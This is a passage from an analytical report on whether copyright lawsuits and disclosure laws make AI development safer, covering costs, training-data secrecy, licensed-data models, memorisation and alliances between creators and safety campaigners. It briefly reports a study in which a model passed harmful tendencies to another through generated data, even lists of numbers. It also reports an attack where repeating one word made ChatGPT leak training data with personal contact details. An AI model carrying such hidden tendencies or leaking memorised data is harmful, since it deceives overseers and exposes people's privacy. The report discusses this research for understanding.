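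A copyright bill can reduce safety spending. If the developer has only $1 billion, paying the bill leaves it with $400 million to lose in an accident, and its best choice of safety spending falls to $10 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It is most likely to affect small or heavily indebted companies.

The formula leaves out several indirect effects. Copyright pressure might, for example, lead a developer to hide its training data or to train on something else. The evidence for these effects is uneven:

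| Possible effect of copyright pressure | Likely result for safety | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher costs and delays | Small for the largest developers | Revenue data, but no public safety budgets |
| Secrecy about training data | Harmful | Data on secrecy, argument about its cause |
| Different training data | Mixed | Experiments, mostly on small models |
| Fewer developers | Unclear | Mostly argument |
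| Less memorised text | Better privacy, little else | Experiments |
| Alliances with safety campaigners | Occasionally helpful | A few political disputes |

### Costs and delays

Copyright bills have become smaller relative to the largest developers' income. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $65 billion a year in July 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). At that rate, the settlement equals a little over eight days of revenue. OpenAI's rate was above $40 billion a year, so the news publishers' $8.1 billion claim equals about ten weeks of its revenue at most.

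Outsiders cannot tell whether such payments take money from safety work or from work on more capable models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on all nine that concerned computing, including how a company divides its computing power among its teams.

Delay could improve safety if developers or governments used the extra time well. But no such delay to a leading model is known, and a lawsuit against one developer gives its competitors no reason to wait. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, has called creators' lawsuits a "legal speed bump", which seems about right. ByteDance's short delay of its video model did improve safety in one way, because the new controls on real people's faces also made deepfakes harder to produce.

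### Whether lawsuits make developers hide their data

Outside researchers can't judge some safety tests without knowing what a model was trained on. A model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data, and Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Researchers with access to the training data can also check whether a developer included material on, say, dangerous viruses.

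Companies disclose very little about this data. On average, they scored 31 per cent for disclosing how they acquired it and 15 per cent for disclosing basic properties such as its size and languages. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has widely reported other companies' deals.

The average score across all topics fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This drop exaggerates the change, because the researchers made the test harder and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They also added companies, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14.

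Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure. That makes sense, since a developer that lists the books it copied gives the copyright holders evidence. Developers that publish their data are also easier to target. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Pile, a public collection of training text that drew copyright takedown notices.

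But lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, because companies averaged only 26 per cent on computing, which copyright does not cover. When OpenAI withheld details of GPT-4's training data in March 2023, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. IBM scored 100 per cent on both data and computing, so a company can be open about both if it chooses.

Lawsuits have also exposed data that companies had kept secret, including Anthropic's 7 million pirated copies and Suno's huge collection of recordings. Copyright pressure may therefore make companies volunteer less information but eventually force them to admit more.

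### Laws that require disclosure

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad and gave no details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Enforcement would probably rely on the state's unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains.

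The European Union requires more detail and can impose much larger fines. Its six-page template has sections on public datasets, private data, web pages, users' data and synthetic data, which AI models generate. The duty began in August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty began.

Many large developers did not file summaries during that first year. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the four summaries they did find, along with a similar document from Microsoft:

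| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public research project | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, which trains on licensed data | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Bielik v3 | Polish open project | B+ | C+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document containing this answer to be its official summary.

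The threat of enforcement seems to have helped. By August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* included summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, although the lab's researchers had found some of them only by accident. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80 summaries and still finds many vague or incomplete.

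These summaries are of limited use for safety. The European Commission will not check them against the training data, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The template also asks for relatively little about licensed data. That may satisfy the copyright owners, who have already agreed to the use, but it doesn't help someone looking for hazardous material in the data.

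### Training on other data

A developer can avoid many copyright claims by training only on works that are out of copyright or that their owners have released for anyone to use. To test this approach, Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, computer code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos.

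The researchers trained two versions of a small language model called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. On more than half the tests, the first version beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text. The second was competitive with the models it was compared with, including Meta's Llama 2.

But 2 trillion tokens was already a small amount of training data in 2025. Qwen3, a slightly larger model from Alibaba, had trained on 36 trillion and did better on most tests. Comma's developers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion. Comma therefore shows that small models can be trained without unlicensed text, but not that frontier models can.

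Comma's strengths also cast doubt on the idea that copyright will make AI safer. It did well on academic knowledge and very well on programming, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the Common Pile has too little writing about hobbies, sport and daily life. Scientists and programmers often allow free use of their work, while bloggers and novelists rarely do. A developer avoiding copyright claims might therefore give up fiction and keep biology and code, which matter more for bioweapons and cyberattacks. Comma itself is far too small to pose such a threat.

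Choosing training data carefully can still help if the developer also looks for dangerous material. In 2025 researchers including members of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Britain's AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model still showed little knowledge of the subject after further training on it. The benefit came from removing dangerous text, though, and a developer cannot learn from a licence which text is dangerous.

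Synthetic data is another substitute. It may not remove the copyright problem, since the model that generated it may have trained on unlicensed work, and Kandpal and colleagues left such text out for that reason. A developer that replaced books with synthetic text could also reduce its copyright risk but make its model less safe. Researchers working with Anthropic showed in 2025 that a model trained on another model's output could pick up that model's harmful tendencies, even from lists of numbers, when both had started from the same base model.

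### Fewer and larger developers

Large companies can afford licence fees more easily than small ones. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data. Licensing 100,000 books at HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a title would cost $500 million, which is about fifty times the cost of IBM's model but less than Anthropic earns in three days.

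Costs would be much lower if other courts followed Judge Alsup and allowed training on purchased books. At $20 a copy, the same 100,000 books would cost $2 million, plus the cost of scanning. The effect on small developers therefore depends heavily on whether training itself needs a licence.

People on different sides of the copyright debate worry about the effects of copyright pressure. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition, argues that copyright litigation favours plaintiffs and defendants who can afford to wait, and that artists may receive little of the money. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, warns that countries with strict rules will lose the chance to build models that understand their own languages and cultures. Meta, which has been sued over its own training data, paid for Biga's research, but the warning is plausible for countries whose developers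 are small.

So far, models that anyone can download have not fallen far behind closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best of them scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index of ability. But none of the 16 prominent releases it examined included a full account of its training data. Copyright risk may encourage developers to publish a model's weights without fully disclosing its training data, because the weights reveal much less about what they copied than the data would.

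European law also gives copyright special treatment. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from most of the EU's documentation duties unless their models pose risks on a very large scale. According to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The good grades for Apertus and SmolLM3 suggest that small developers can produce at least the summary.

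Claims about whether fewer developers would make AI safer rest mostly on argument rather than evidence. Regulators could watch five companies more easily than fifty, and a developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back if someone removes the safeguards. But independent researchers use open models and data to find problems that companies miss. If high licence fees drove out universities and non-profits while the largest companies kept racing each other, safety would probably suffer.

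### Memorised text and private information

Efforts to stop models from reproducing copyrighted text can also protect privacy, because a model that has memorised a song's lyrics may also have memorised somebody's phone number. In the formula, the copyright bill L now depends partly on s, because some work reduces both copyright and privacy risks. A developer facing copyright claims therefore has a reason to do more of that work.

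The best evidence concerns repeated text in training data. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models generated a passage about a thousand times as often if it appeared ten times in the data instead of once. Removing duplicates therefore makes both novels and personal details harder to extract from a model. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-token sequences. They also replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with labels.

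Using only freely licensed text can undo some of this benefit. Because such text is scarce, the researchers trained Comma on some sources many times, which makes memorisation more likely. If Comma repeats an old public-domain chat log, there should be no copyright complaint, but the people named in the log might object.

Filters on a chatbot's answers offer weaker protection, because the text remains in the model's weights. In 2023, researchers including staff at Google DeepMind asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced passages from its training data, some containing people's contact details.

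Copyright pressure does little to reduce more serious dangers. A person building a weapon needs facts and methods, which copyright does not protect. A model can give accurate instructions without repeating a sentence from its training data.

### Creators and safety campaigners

Creators organised quickly against generative AI. In 2023 country singers, romance novelists, video game artists and voice actors asked the US government to protect their livelihoods, according to an Associated Press report summarised by IFACCA (2023), an international federation of arts councils. The Concept Art Association raised more than $270,000 to pay for a lobbyist, according to Combrinck's *Progress in the fight against unethical AI* (2025).

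Some people who worried that AI could cause human extinction wanted to support creators' copyright lawsuits. In 2023 a campaigner proposed that donors interested in AI safety pay for the suits, because courts could enforce existing law sooner than legislatures could pass new laws. A supporter compared creators to residents who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view, and said an environmental group would still be wise to join them.

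Other safety campaigners disagreed. One thought the lawsuits would be only a minor nuisance to AI companies and would alienate sympathetic people inside them. Another liked the lawsuits but pointed out that royalties could satisfy creators without making AI safer, and preferred to spend money on campaigning for a global pause.

The two groups have since supported the same causes several times. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 people in the entertainment industry backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed the bill, which did not deal with copyright. In 2025 the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am joined AI researchers in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely.

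Creators' biggest success came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the final effort because she wanted to protect children and her state's musicians, who had recently gained rights over their voices. The ban could have blocked the state safety laws that followed. AI safety groups, child-safety groups and many state officials also opposed it, so creators were not solely responsible for its removal.

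Disputes over pay can also delay safety laws. Britain's government had planned a short bill on the most powerful AI models. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had put it off by at least a year to prepare a larger bill that would also cover copyright. Ministers had also been reluctant to regulate ahead of the Trump administration, so copyright was probably not the only cause.

The EU's AI Office enforces rules on both copyright and safety, and copyright does not seem to have distracted it from safety. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) reports that the office asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that month about their security practices, including how they test models for cybersecurity risks.

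Companies that own copyrights may be unreliable allies for safety campaigners, because payment can give them a stake in AI's growth, as Warner's settlement with Suno did. Unions have a more lasting reason to want limits, because their members' jobs remain at risk. But unions' aims also differ from safety campaigners' aims, because a safe model could still put session musicians out of work.
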